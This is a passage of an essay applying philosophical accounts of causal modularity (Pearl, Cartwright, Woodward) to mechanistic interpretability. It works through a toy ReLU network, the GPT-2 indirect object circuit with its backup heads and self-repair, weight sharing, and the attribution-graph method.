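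Pearl and Cartwright returned to the dispute in 2010, when he reviewed her book in *Nancy Cartwright on Hunting Causes* and she answered in *Reply To Steel And Pearl*. In an open letter to her that May, Pearl wrote that he had difficulty understanding her causal pluralism, the view that different systems call for different causal concepts and methods. The toaster and the sealed device are not counterexamples to Pearl's definition of an intervention, because the definition requires no physical process. But the definition does not guarantee that the altered model correctly describes anything, so someone with a real device still has to find out whether the remaining equations would hold.

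### Why separate variation is common anyway

If modularity is not guaranteed, its presence needs an explanation. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward ask which features of the world allow causal reasoning to succeed. They include modularity, the possibility of interventions and the statistical independence of many variables. They compare such features to the direction of daylight. Human vision infers the shape of objects from shading by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually true but did not have to be.

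They treat modularity as a matter of degree. Two coupled springs are modular to the extent that someone can change the behaviour of one, for instance by heating it, without changing the other. A system may have no modular description at a given level of detail. Woodward is one of them, so this is a notable concession to Cartwright, who had taken him to regard modularity as a universal feature of causal systems. The remaining dispute is about how often modularity fails and what to say about causation when it does.

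Physics is part of the explanation. Gravity and electromagnetism weaken with distance, most large objects are electrically neutral, and the gravity between everyday objects is tiny compared with the earth's pull. Objects even a short distance apart therefore tend to vary independently, and disturbing one usually has little effect on the other. This applies much less to the parts of a toaster or a carburettor, because they touch or share a wall. That may be why compact machines are such good examples of coupling.

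Whether parts can be varied separately also depends on the level of detail. In principle, the exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend on where its owner is sitting, because of gravity, but the position of the cup does not. Rainfall counts as independent of crop growth over five years, even if farming affects the climate in the long run. When the toaster's bolts are removed, the lever no longer has to carry the rack, so it springs forward slightly faster. This makes no difference in a model that records only whether the lever has moved. But a model that included the lever's timing to a thousandth of a second would need a new equation for the lever, and removing the bolts would no longer be a clean intervention on the rack.

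For living things, Weinberger and colleagues appeal instead to natural selection, which they think can be expected to produce modular brains and genomes in many cases. Biologists often assume that they can knock out one gene without reorganizing the whole gene regulatory network, and in many studies the evidence supports this assumption. In their later summary, *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward insist that how far a system has such features is an empirical question to be settled case by case.

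A system could violate modularity so badly that causal analysis would be in doubt. Weinberger and colleagues discuss a hypothetical gene network in which intervening on one gene changes the causal relations throughout. If the changes are massive enough, they say, it is an open question whether it is useful to speak of "the" causal structure of the network at all. Cartwright's toaster and carburettor are much less extreme. The toaster's bolts tie the rack to one lever, and the carburettor's throat links a few relations in a way that an engineer can write down and calculate.

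## A three-unit network: what holds by construction and what does not

In a neural network, the question of whether someone can change one part alone has an easier answer than in a toaster or a carburettor, because the program that runs the network carries out each operation as a separate step. A network with three units is small enough to check by hand:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − a)

y = a + b

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The input is x and the output is y. Unit b receives both x and a, much as a later layer of a transformer receives the residual stream.

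If x is 3, then a is 3, b is ReLU(3 − 3) = 0, and y is 3. b is 0 on every ordinary run. For a positive x, a equals x, so x − a is 0. For a negative x, a is 0, so x − a is negative and ReLU turns it into 0.

Suppose a researcher keeps x at 3 but sets a to 0. Then b is ReLU(3 − 0) = 3, so y is still 3.

### The full computation graph

These three equations are the network's full computation graph, and they meet both the equation-level and the variable-level requirement exactly. To set a, the researcher adds a line that overwrites a after the program computes it. The lines for b and y then run as written. If the researcher sets b to 2 instead, a stays at 3 and y becomes 5. Setting y to 9 changes neither a nor b. In the earlier experiment, b went from 0 to 3 while its equation stayed the same.

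Unlike the grill's equations, the network's equations hold for any number the computer can store accurately. ReLU never outputs −4, but a researcher can still set a to −4, and the equations correctly give b = 7 and y = 3. Unusual values may make a large network behave strangely, but its equations will still describe that behaviour correctly.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, summarize it in the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph". They also point out that in a standard language model no activation is a parent of one at an earlier token. Overwriting an activation at the last token of a prompt therefore cannot change activations at earlier tokens, which is consistent with the variable-level requirement.

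None of this is evidence that anyone understands the network. A network with random weights meets both requirements just as well.

### Two senses of "modular"

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the most developed formal treatment of networks as causal models. They identify a sense in which interventions that set a variable to a value are modular. The order of two such interventions does not matter if they target different variables, and the later one cancels the earlier if they target the same variable. In the three-unit network, setting a to 0 and b to 2 gives y = 2 in either order, and setting a to 0 and then to 1 has the same result as only setting it to 1. Geiger and colleagues call components that behave this way separable and count individual activations and attention heads among them.

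This is a useful test of whether a proposed set of components can serve as variables, but it is weaker than the equation-level requirement. The two properties follow from what it means to replace an equation with a constant, so they hold in any causal model, including a false one such as the model that computes the grill's gas level from its flame. A researcher who has shown that components are modular in this sense still has to show that the equations connecting them are right.

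### A circuit model that fits every ordinary run

Someone who watched the three-unit network in use would see that b is always 0 and might leave it out. The resulting circuit model has two equations:

a = ReLU(x)

y = a

This model gives the correct output for every input, positive or negative. It fails when someone lowers a. The table shows what happens when x is 3:

| Value of a | Value of b | Actual y | y in the circuit model |
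|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no intervention) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The actual output is always the larger of a and x. The equation y = a therefore fails the test for level invariance over the range from 0 to 3, since a is on the equation's right-hand side.

The circuit model still meets the variable-level requirement. Its arrows run from x to a and from a to y, so the requirement is only that setting y does not change a or x, and that setting a does not change x. As with the farm models that had the right arrows but the wrong numbers, checking for missing arrows does not reveal the fault.

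A defender of the circuit model could restrict the range instead. If no input is ever above 10, then y = a holds whenever someone sets a to 10 or more. Under the equation-level requirement, the equation only has to hold for some range of values, so the circuit model meets it. But this range excludes 0, which an ablation would use, and almost every value that a takes in ordinary use. Anyone who offers the model as an explanation would have to add that it covers increases in a but not decreases.

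Activation patching can miss the fault for the same reason. If a researcher saves a = 5 from a run with x = 5 and patches it into a run with x = 3, the output rises to 5, as the circuit model predicts. Patching a = 3 into the run with x = 5 leaves the output at 5, although the circuit model predicts 3.

### Tests that the circuit model passes

Some common standards for circuits would accept y = a. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a circuit as a minimal part of the computation graph that drives the network's behaviour, and add that an interpretation should still hold when anything outside the circuit is ablated. Unit a alone reproduces every output, and ablating b by setting it to 0 changes nothing on an ordinary run.

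Sun and Toneva use such ablations to generate new networks, which they treat as causally equivalent to the original and as sharing its interpretation. Here the new network would be the original with b fixed at 0. The two networks give the same output for every input, but if we set a to 0 when x is 3, the new network outputs 0 and the original outputs 3. The circuit model is therefore a correct account of the network without b, but it was meant to explain the original.

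A stricter standard in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), completeness, does reveal the problem. A circuit is complete if it and the whole network still behave alike when we ablate the same parts of both. Without a, the circuit gives 0 and the network gives 3, so the circuit is incomplete. The same framework also requires a circuit to be minimal, with no components that are unnecessary for its function. If that function includes only the outputs on ordinary runs, minimality excludes b but completeness requires it.

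The failure has practical consequences. Williams and colleagues consider it a key virtue of mechanistic explanations that they show how to change or control what they explain. Someone who trusted the circuit model and wanted to suppress the output would set a to 0, which would not suppress it.

The same experiment can also mislead someone who has no model. Ablating a does not change the output, so a might seem to play no part, although all of y comes from a on the ordinary run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that methods based on counterfactual interventions systematically miss causes when more than one would have been enough for the effect, and that causal influence is not always transitive. In this network, lowering a from 3 to 0 raises b, and raising b with a held at 0 raises y, but lowering a does not change y. Language models contain backup components that produce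 similar results, and McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer often compensates for an ablated one.

### How to leave a variable out

A smaller model need not be wrong. Geiger and colleagues define an operation called marginalization, which removes a variable and connects its parents directly to its children. In practice, the modeller substitutes the removed variable's equation wherever the variable appears. Removing b in this way gives

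a = ReLU(x)

y = a + ReLU(x − a)

This model has an arrow from x to y, and it correctly gives 3 when someone sets a to 0. It has one fewer variable than the full graph, but the equation for y now includes all of b's computation.

Removing a as well leaves y = ReLU(x), which is correct in a model that contains only the input and the output. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) proves the same for any feedforward network by substituting one layer into the next until each output is a function of the input alone. Such a model meets the equation-level requirement but does not explain how the network computes anything. The problem with y = a is that it keeps a but omits another route from the input to the output.

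The same mistake is easy to make in a more elaborate case. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their theory with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units are

d₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

d₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and the output is half their sum. For 5 and 2, the units are 3, 0 and 7, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues first remove t, which correctly gives ½(d₁ + d₂ + x₁ + x₂). They then merge d₁ and d₂ into a single variable and reduce that variable to a yes or no: is x₁ at least as large as x₂? In their final model, the output is x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no.

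The final model is right on every ordinary run, and they present it as an abstraction of the network. But suppose the inputs are 5 and 2, and someone sets d₁ to 0 and d₂ to 3, the values they would have if the inputs were swapped. The yes-or-no variable becomes "no", so the final model predicts an output of 2. The network outputs ½(0 + 3 + 5 + 2) = 5, because it adds the size of the difference to the sum and halves the result, without using which number is larger. The final model's equation for the output therefore fails under an intervention on one of its variables, just as y = a does.

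### Editing a weight instead of setting an activation

Researchers can also change a network by editing its weights. A further requirement then becomes relevant, the weight-level requirement that an edit can alter one component's equation without altering any other component's equation. Two units that share a weight w violate it:

a₁ = ReLU(w × x₁)

a₂ = ReLU(w × x₂)

Suppose w is 2, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 4, so that a₁ is 6 and a₂ is 8. Setting a₁ to 0 leaves a₂ at 8, and setting a₂ leaves a₁ at 6, so the units meet both of the other requirements. But both units use w, which resembles the width of the carburettor's throat in this respect, so editing w to 1 changes a₁ to 3 and a₂ to 4.

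The coupling arises because the units share one stored copy of w. A programmer could give each unit its own copy, which would not change any output, and then edit one copy. A researcher could also replace the equation for a₁ with a₁ = ReLU(x₁) during a run and leave the other equation as it was. Asiaee and others call this kind of change, which replaces an equation with a new function, a soft intervention. Either method can change the equation for a₁ alone, which is impossible by editing the shared w.

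The failure also depends on treating w as a constant. If the modeller makes w a variable with arrows to both units, editing it sets a common cause, and both equations remain true. This description is legitimate, but it does not help someone who wants to change a₁ without changing a₂.

Transformers share weights on a large scale, because each layer applies the same weights at every token. In McGrath and colleagues' equations for a language model, the same function gives an MLP layer's output at every position. If "The Colosseum is in" has four tokens, each MLP layer computes four output vectors with one set of weights. A researcher can overwrite the layer's output at "Colosseum" without changing its equation at "in". Editing the layer's weights, however, changes the equation at all four positions and in every other prompt.

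Two different attention heads may still meet the weight-level requirement with respect to each other if each has its own weights, but the same head at two different tokens does not, because it uses the same weights at both. So it matters whether a circuit model's components are heads or heads at particular positions. For example, "This head copies the landmark's location to the last word" is a claim about one position, and patching that position does not show that someone could edit the head to stop the copying without affecting other positions.

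### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training an already trained network further on new examples, directly changes weights rather than activations. Suppose this training rewards the two-unit network for lowering a₁ from 6 to 3 when x₁ is 3, regardless of a₂. Training moves w from 2 to 1, which also lowers a₂ from 8 to 4 when x₂ is 4.

Separate weights would make this avoidable but would not prevent it. Training normally adjusts every unfrozen weight that could reduce the error, so fine-tuning could change all of a network's equations even if the network fully met the weight-level requirement. A circuit model that was correct before fine-tuning therefore needs new tests afterwards, even if it did well under activation patching.

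There is some evidence that targeted edits can be fairly local. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares three methods of splitting a network's weights into smaller pieces. The target features were patterns that a separate tool had extracted from the activations. For each one, the researchers removed the pieces that affected it most. They then ran the edited network on a million tokens and divided the change in the target features by the change in all the others. A score above 1 means that the edit was more selective than a random one. Two of the methods consistently scored above 1, while the third typically scored no better than a random edit.

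These results support a weaker claim than the weight-level requirement. A good score still allows some change in the other features. The experiment also measured activations, not equations, so a feature might have changed only because it depends on a target feature, even though its own equation stayed intact. The results do show that how local an edit is depends heavily on how the researcher divides up the weights.

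### The Markov condition inside a network

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because the networks they study are deterministic. Probability and the causal Markov condition become relevant again once we consider a collection of prompts.

The most detailed model would treat each token as a separate input with no parents. The condition then requires the tokens to be independent, but in real text they are not. If one token is "Eiffel", the next is very likely to be "Tower". Neither token causes the other inside the network, because both are inputs. *Neural Network Attributions* proves that a feedforward network is a structural causal model by assuming that each input depends on its own independent source of noise, and ordinary language violates this assumption.

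The simplest remedy is to treat the whole prompt as one variable, X, as Asiaee does with the input of his small network, so that there are no separate inputs to be correlated. Every activation is a fixed function of its parents, so once we know their values it cannot vary and is trivially independent of everything else. The full computation graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition, again by construction. A deterministic forward pass has no counterpart to Cartwright's factory, where two products still vary randomly, and together, when their common cause is fixed.

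Once the tokens are merged, the graph no longer shows which one matters. A forum post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model whose two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, though only one affects the output. The post shows that a simplified model in which the other input determines the output can pass a formal test of abstraction, because the test intervenes only on an intermediate variable. When the input that matters is 1 and the other is 0, the simplified model predicts 0 while the true output is 1. Treating the two inputs as one variable avoids the false claim, but to find out which input affects the output, a researcher has to vary them separately, even if such combinations never occur in ordinary use.

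Circuit models rarely include the whole prompt as a variable. They usually mention one or two of its properties, and this allows a different violation of the Markov condition. Suppose L is 1 if a prompt mentions a landmark and 0 if it does not, and an upstream component s is 1 if the prompt is in French and 0 if it is in English. All four combinations are equally common. Two heads, p and q, both read from s:

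p = L + s

q = L + s

y = p + q

A researcher who has overlooked s would write p = L + U₁ and q = L + U₂, and keep the same equation for y. This circuit model meets the equation-level requirement. Setting p to 0 leaves q at L + s and y at p + q, so every equation except the one for p still holds. The model also meets the variable-level requirement, because p and q do not affect each other and neither affects L.

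The Markov condition fails because U₁ and U₂ are both s. Among prompts that mention a landmark, p and q are each 1 half the time and 2 half the time, but they are always equal. If they were independent given L, both would be 2 in a quarter of these prompts, but both are 2 in half of them.

Whether this matters depends on how the researcher uses the model. On any single prompt, they can read off q, set p to 0 and correctly predict that y will equal q. But someone who multiplies the probabilities of p and q given L will predict that y is 3 for half of the landmark prompts, when it is always 2 or 4. Someone who looks only at recorded activations may also wrongly conclude that one head affects the other. A researcher with access to the network can trace both heads back through the full computation graph to the missing cause, s, and add it to the model. An economist who saw the same pattern in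 old records might never find the missing cause.

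## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: heads that change their role when others are removed

In the three-unit network, unit b does nothing until someone lowers a. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, behave similarly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them in *Interpretability in the Wild* while studying how the model completes one kind of sentence. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on the circuit that performs this task, so there is a good deal of evidence about how its parts respond when others are removed.

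### The task and the seven groups of heads

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John is the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from templates, with random names, places and objects. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and they measured performance by the logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time.

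They traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination. The other heads stay at the values they had on the original sentence. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, in which no name occurs twice. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
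|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
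| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the weights that determine what each head writes. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They ran fewer checks on the duplicate token and induction heads because they lacked time.

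For the S-inhibition heads they came close to writing a structural equation. These heads send the name movers two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. Wang and colleagues patched in signals from altered sentences and summarized the results as

Logit difference ≈ 2.31 × Position + 0.99 × Identity

Each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and Identity is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the equation gives −3.30. The model's actual figure was −3.16, so it preferred "John". Setting the quantities on an equation's right-hand side tests for level invariance, and this equation roughly passes, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. The test is mild because the two coefficients come from the same six results.

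### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies of them. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names, which keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name to choose. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, to about 3.4.

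They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had become the main contributors. They named the eight most important ones backup name movers, using a cut-off that they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble weaker name movers in normal operation, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another attends more to the subject, and the last attends to the subject's second mention. The negative name movers also changed, and one began to raise the score of "Mary" instead of lowering it.

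A circuit model that leaves out the backup heads violates the equation-level requirement, as y = a did in the three-unit network, because it wrongly predicts that the logit difference will collapse when the name movers are removed. A model that includes the backup heads but has no path to them from the name movers also violates the variable-level requirement, since setting the name movers changes the activations of heads that they do not affect in the model. Adding arrows from the name movers to the backup heads fixes both problems. GPT-2's own equations do not change, since the later heads apply their usual weights to a residual stream that no longer contains the name movers' output.

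The arrows cannot reach all eight backup heads, however. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and two of the backup heads are also in layer 9. Heads in the same layer do not affect one another, so those two have the same activations with or without the name movers. If their measured contribution changes, the change must come from how later parts of the network process their output. For these two, "backup" describes their importance after the knockout, not a change in what they do.

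*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested the arrow to the two negative name movers directly, by replacing only what they receive from the name movers. The negative name movers then attended almost equally to the two names, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. This added arrow therefore has experimental support beyond its use in explaining the missing drop.

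Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give another reason to think that the backup heads work in one fixed way. They found that these heads move names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names there too. So "backup" describes what these heads do on a particular kind of sentence, and a head's equation covers more cases than the role researchers give it.

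### Completeness as a test of joint interventions

Wang and colleagues proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for a circuit. To test faithfulness, they knocked out everything outside the circuit and compared the remaining performance with the whole model's. Their circuit achieved 87 per cent of the whole model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46.

Faithfulness involves no intervention inside the circuit, so it can miss a second route. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical routes, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of these routes is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails completely and the model still works.

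Completeness, the standard that y = a failed in the three-unit network, generalizes this comparison. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of components in the circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, and let C∖K and M∖K be what remains after knocking out K. The circuit is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every K. Knocking out K is a joint setting intervention, since it replaces several equations with fixed values at once. F(C∖K) is the circuit's prediction for that intervention, and F(M∖K) is the result. If the circuit's remaining equations hold in the whole model, the two figures should agree.

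So completeness tests the equation-level requirement more strictly than removing heads one at a time would, because a route that compensates for the loss of any single head may be visible only when several are removed. The test is less strict in other ways. It compares averages over many sentences, so errors on individual sentences can cancel. It measures only the output, so two wrong equations inside the circuit could offset each other. It also sets activations only to their averages, and an equation that holds at those values could fail at others.

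The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, and found only small differences. They also searched for bad cases by choosing one component at a time to maximize the difference. This produced sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the normal logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

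They ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the whole model on faithfulness, closer than the full circuit. But it failed when they removed whole groups of heads, because the model still performed much better than the simpler circuit. Including the backup heads therefore made the circuit match the model under interventions where the simpler one did not. The search for bad cases found similarly large differences for both circuits, so the added heads did not make the circuit modular in general. The missing arrows could lead through other heads or through the MLP layers, which the study did not try to explain. GPT-2 small cannot perform the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.

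Minimality requires that each head still matter to the circuit after some set K of other heads has been removed. The choice of K is important for a backup head, which may look useless until the name movers are removed. Every head met this criterion, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the normal logit difference. Minimality has little to do with modularity, because an equation can include a superfluous parent and still hold under every intervention.

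### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute to the backup heads in GPT-2, but compensation can arise without it.

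They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated each attention and MLP layer by substituting values from other prompts. For each ablation they compared the layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that score when everything else is held at its normal value. The total effect is the change in the score when the rest of the network is free to respond. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the network made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

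Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally push the preferred answer's score down and now pushed it down less. In Rushing and Nanda's example of this second mechanism, a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, so the net contribution is 0.3. A circuit model with no arrow between the two predicts that removing the head will lower the score by 1. The actual drop is 0.3, because the later component no longer subtracts 0.7.

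That model fails the variable-level requirement. Adding an arrow from the head to the later component, with the equation Later component = −0.7 × Head, fixes it. McGrath and colleagues' results suggest that a repair this simple could work for some layers. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. It was much worse for early and very late layers.

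Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head eliminates a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens.

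A straight line fits these results less well. The amount of repair for the same head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from a few neurons in the MLP layers. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each of these layers, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of one head's contribution. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. The final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream, also made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this figure as precise.

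The head does affect these neurons, but one coefficient for each arrow will not be enough to describe its effect. The neurons also respond to the rest of the residual stream, so their equations need more parent variables, and each added variable brings the circuit model closer to the full computation graph.

Rushing and Nanda think repair is less of a problem for discovering circuits. It is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head will generally still look important. This is a fair defence of using ablation to choose which heads to include, but it does not help someone who wants the circuit model to predict how much the output will change.

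### Repair or ordinary dependence

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components already oppose one another in the undamaged model, whereas the term "self-repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it. In the indirect object task, the seven heads that the paper's method can reach and that follow its proposed law all act as counterweights. The paper treats an ablation as a dose, so setting an activation to zero gives a different dose from setting it to its average. If this is right, the missing arrow represents an ordinary causal relation that holds before and after the ablation, and the modeller does not need a separate equation for damaged networks.

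Layers can also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare the directions of what different layers add to the residual stream. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

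That figure is a correlation, which a common cause could explain, so Patrawala and colleagues intervened by scaling one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. At zero, some layers began to push in the direction of the missing contribution. A circuit model of these networks that treats neighbouring layers as independent therefore fails the variable-level requirement, even if nobody removes a layer entirely. Adding an arrow from each layer to the next would again help, but its equation cannot be a uniform reduction, because they also found that the next layer cancels some parts of the contribution and strengthens others.

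The pattern develops during training. In one model it was absent 5 per cent of the way through and visible at 21 per cent. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for the missing parts by ranking the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small by how much each one's effect grows once the three name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup head then outranks a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. When the ranking uses ordinary ablations of one head at a time, the figure is 60 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so single interventions reveal backups poorly. The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues picked out the eight backup heads by their effect after the same knockout.

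In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates ten retrieval heads, which bring information forward from earlier in the text. The network makes up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop, and 0.51 of that comes from remaining heads and MLP layers outside the copy-suppression group. The paper also damages retrieval heads in Pythia-410M by rounding their weights to four bits, deliberately badly, and other components again compensate.

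The compensation in the second experiment does not violate the weight-level requirement. The rounding changes the equations of the chosen heads but not the weights of the other heads, which respond only to changed inputs. An engineer can therefore edit one head without altering another's equation, and still find that the edit changes the model's behaviour much less than they would expect from the head's own contribution.

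### When the prompt changes

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where GPT-2 small would go wrong. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, performance did not drop, so the extra length was not the cause.

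Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts, 200 of each kind. In one kind the indirect object occurs twice, and in the other three times. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. These are the logit differences:

| Occurrences of the indirect object | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
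|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The excess is an artefact of the knockouts. The original circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the subject's second mention, because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. The knockouts therefore remove the signal that "Mary" has also occurred before. In the whole model, one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it concentrates on "John", which leads to the right answer.

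Changing a name in the prompt is an intervention on an input. The second "Mary" affects that S-inhibition head, but the original circuit has no path from one to the other, so it fails the variable-level requirement. Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections, ten for each extra mention, and needed no new heads. When the name occurs three times, this reduces the circuit's error from 1.95 to 0.25. When it occurs twice, the error only falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the circuit goes from doing better than the model to doing worse. The added connections are correct, but the circuit is still missing something else. Some shortfall is unsurprising, since the original circuit also falls 0.36 short of the model on the original prompts.

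The circuit also varies with the order of the names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt, and in GPT-2 small these fall cleanly into two clusters, one for prompts where the indirect object comes first and one for prompts where the subject does. Nainani and colleagues had already found that one of the previous token heads attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

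A connection in GPT-2 can carry a strong signal on one prompt and almost none on another while its equation stays the same, so this does not mean that GPT-2 has two sets of equations. A circuit model built from prompts with one name order may hold under interventions on its heads but fail when the order changes. Such a model is invariant but unstable in Evans and Shrapnel's terms. The modeller can restrict the model to one order or add name order as a variable, with arrows to the heads that respond to it.

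Circuits can also differ when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence, and has to supply the next token. They grouped tokens by their frequency in the training data and ran an automatic circuit search on each group, removing connections that seemed to have little effect. The search produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

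The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other groups. A core common to most groups retained at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated searches on the same group gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow two rules with different components, and they were able to tell the two apart. They did not look for differences between token positions, so there might still be some that a more detailed circuit model would show.

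They also found that the usual way of testing a circuit can overstate its accuracy. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The circuit these researchers test has more connections than the one they report, so a good score is no evidence that the reported connections are enough. Wang and colleagues' knockouts are open to the same objection, because they remove heads but leave all the connections among the remaining ones.

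Two different circuits for the same task can both be right if the claim about each is only that it is sufficient for the behaviour. As complete sets of structural equations, they conflict wherever one has an arrow that the other lacks, and ablating that connection could show which is wrong. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most searches find. This is sensible for finding a stable core, but it may discard a connection that matters only when another is missing, and a circuit must include such connections to meet the equation-level requirement.

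## Attribution graphs: equations that hold while attention is held fixed

Wang and colleagues could write an equation for only one small part of their circuit. A method developed at Anthropic gives an equation for every component, but only for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The equations are simple because the researchers hold every attention pattern at the value it had on that prompt.

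### How the researchers build a graph

Single neurons make poor components because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Training penalizes activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. Many features respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.

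Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. So the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add back the part of each MLP output that the features failed to reproduce, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly, but only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same procedure.

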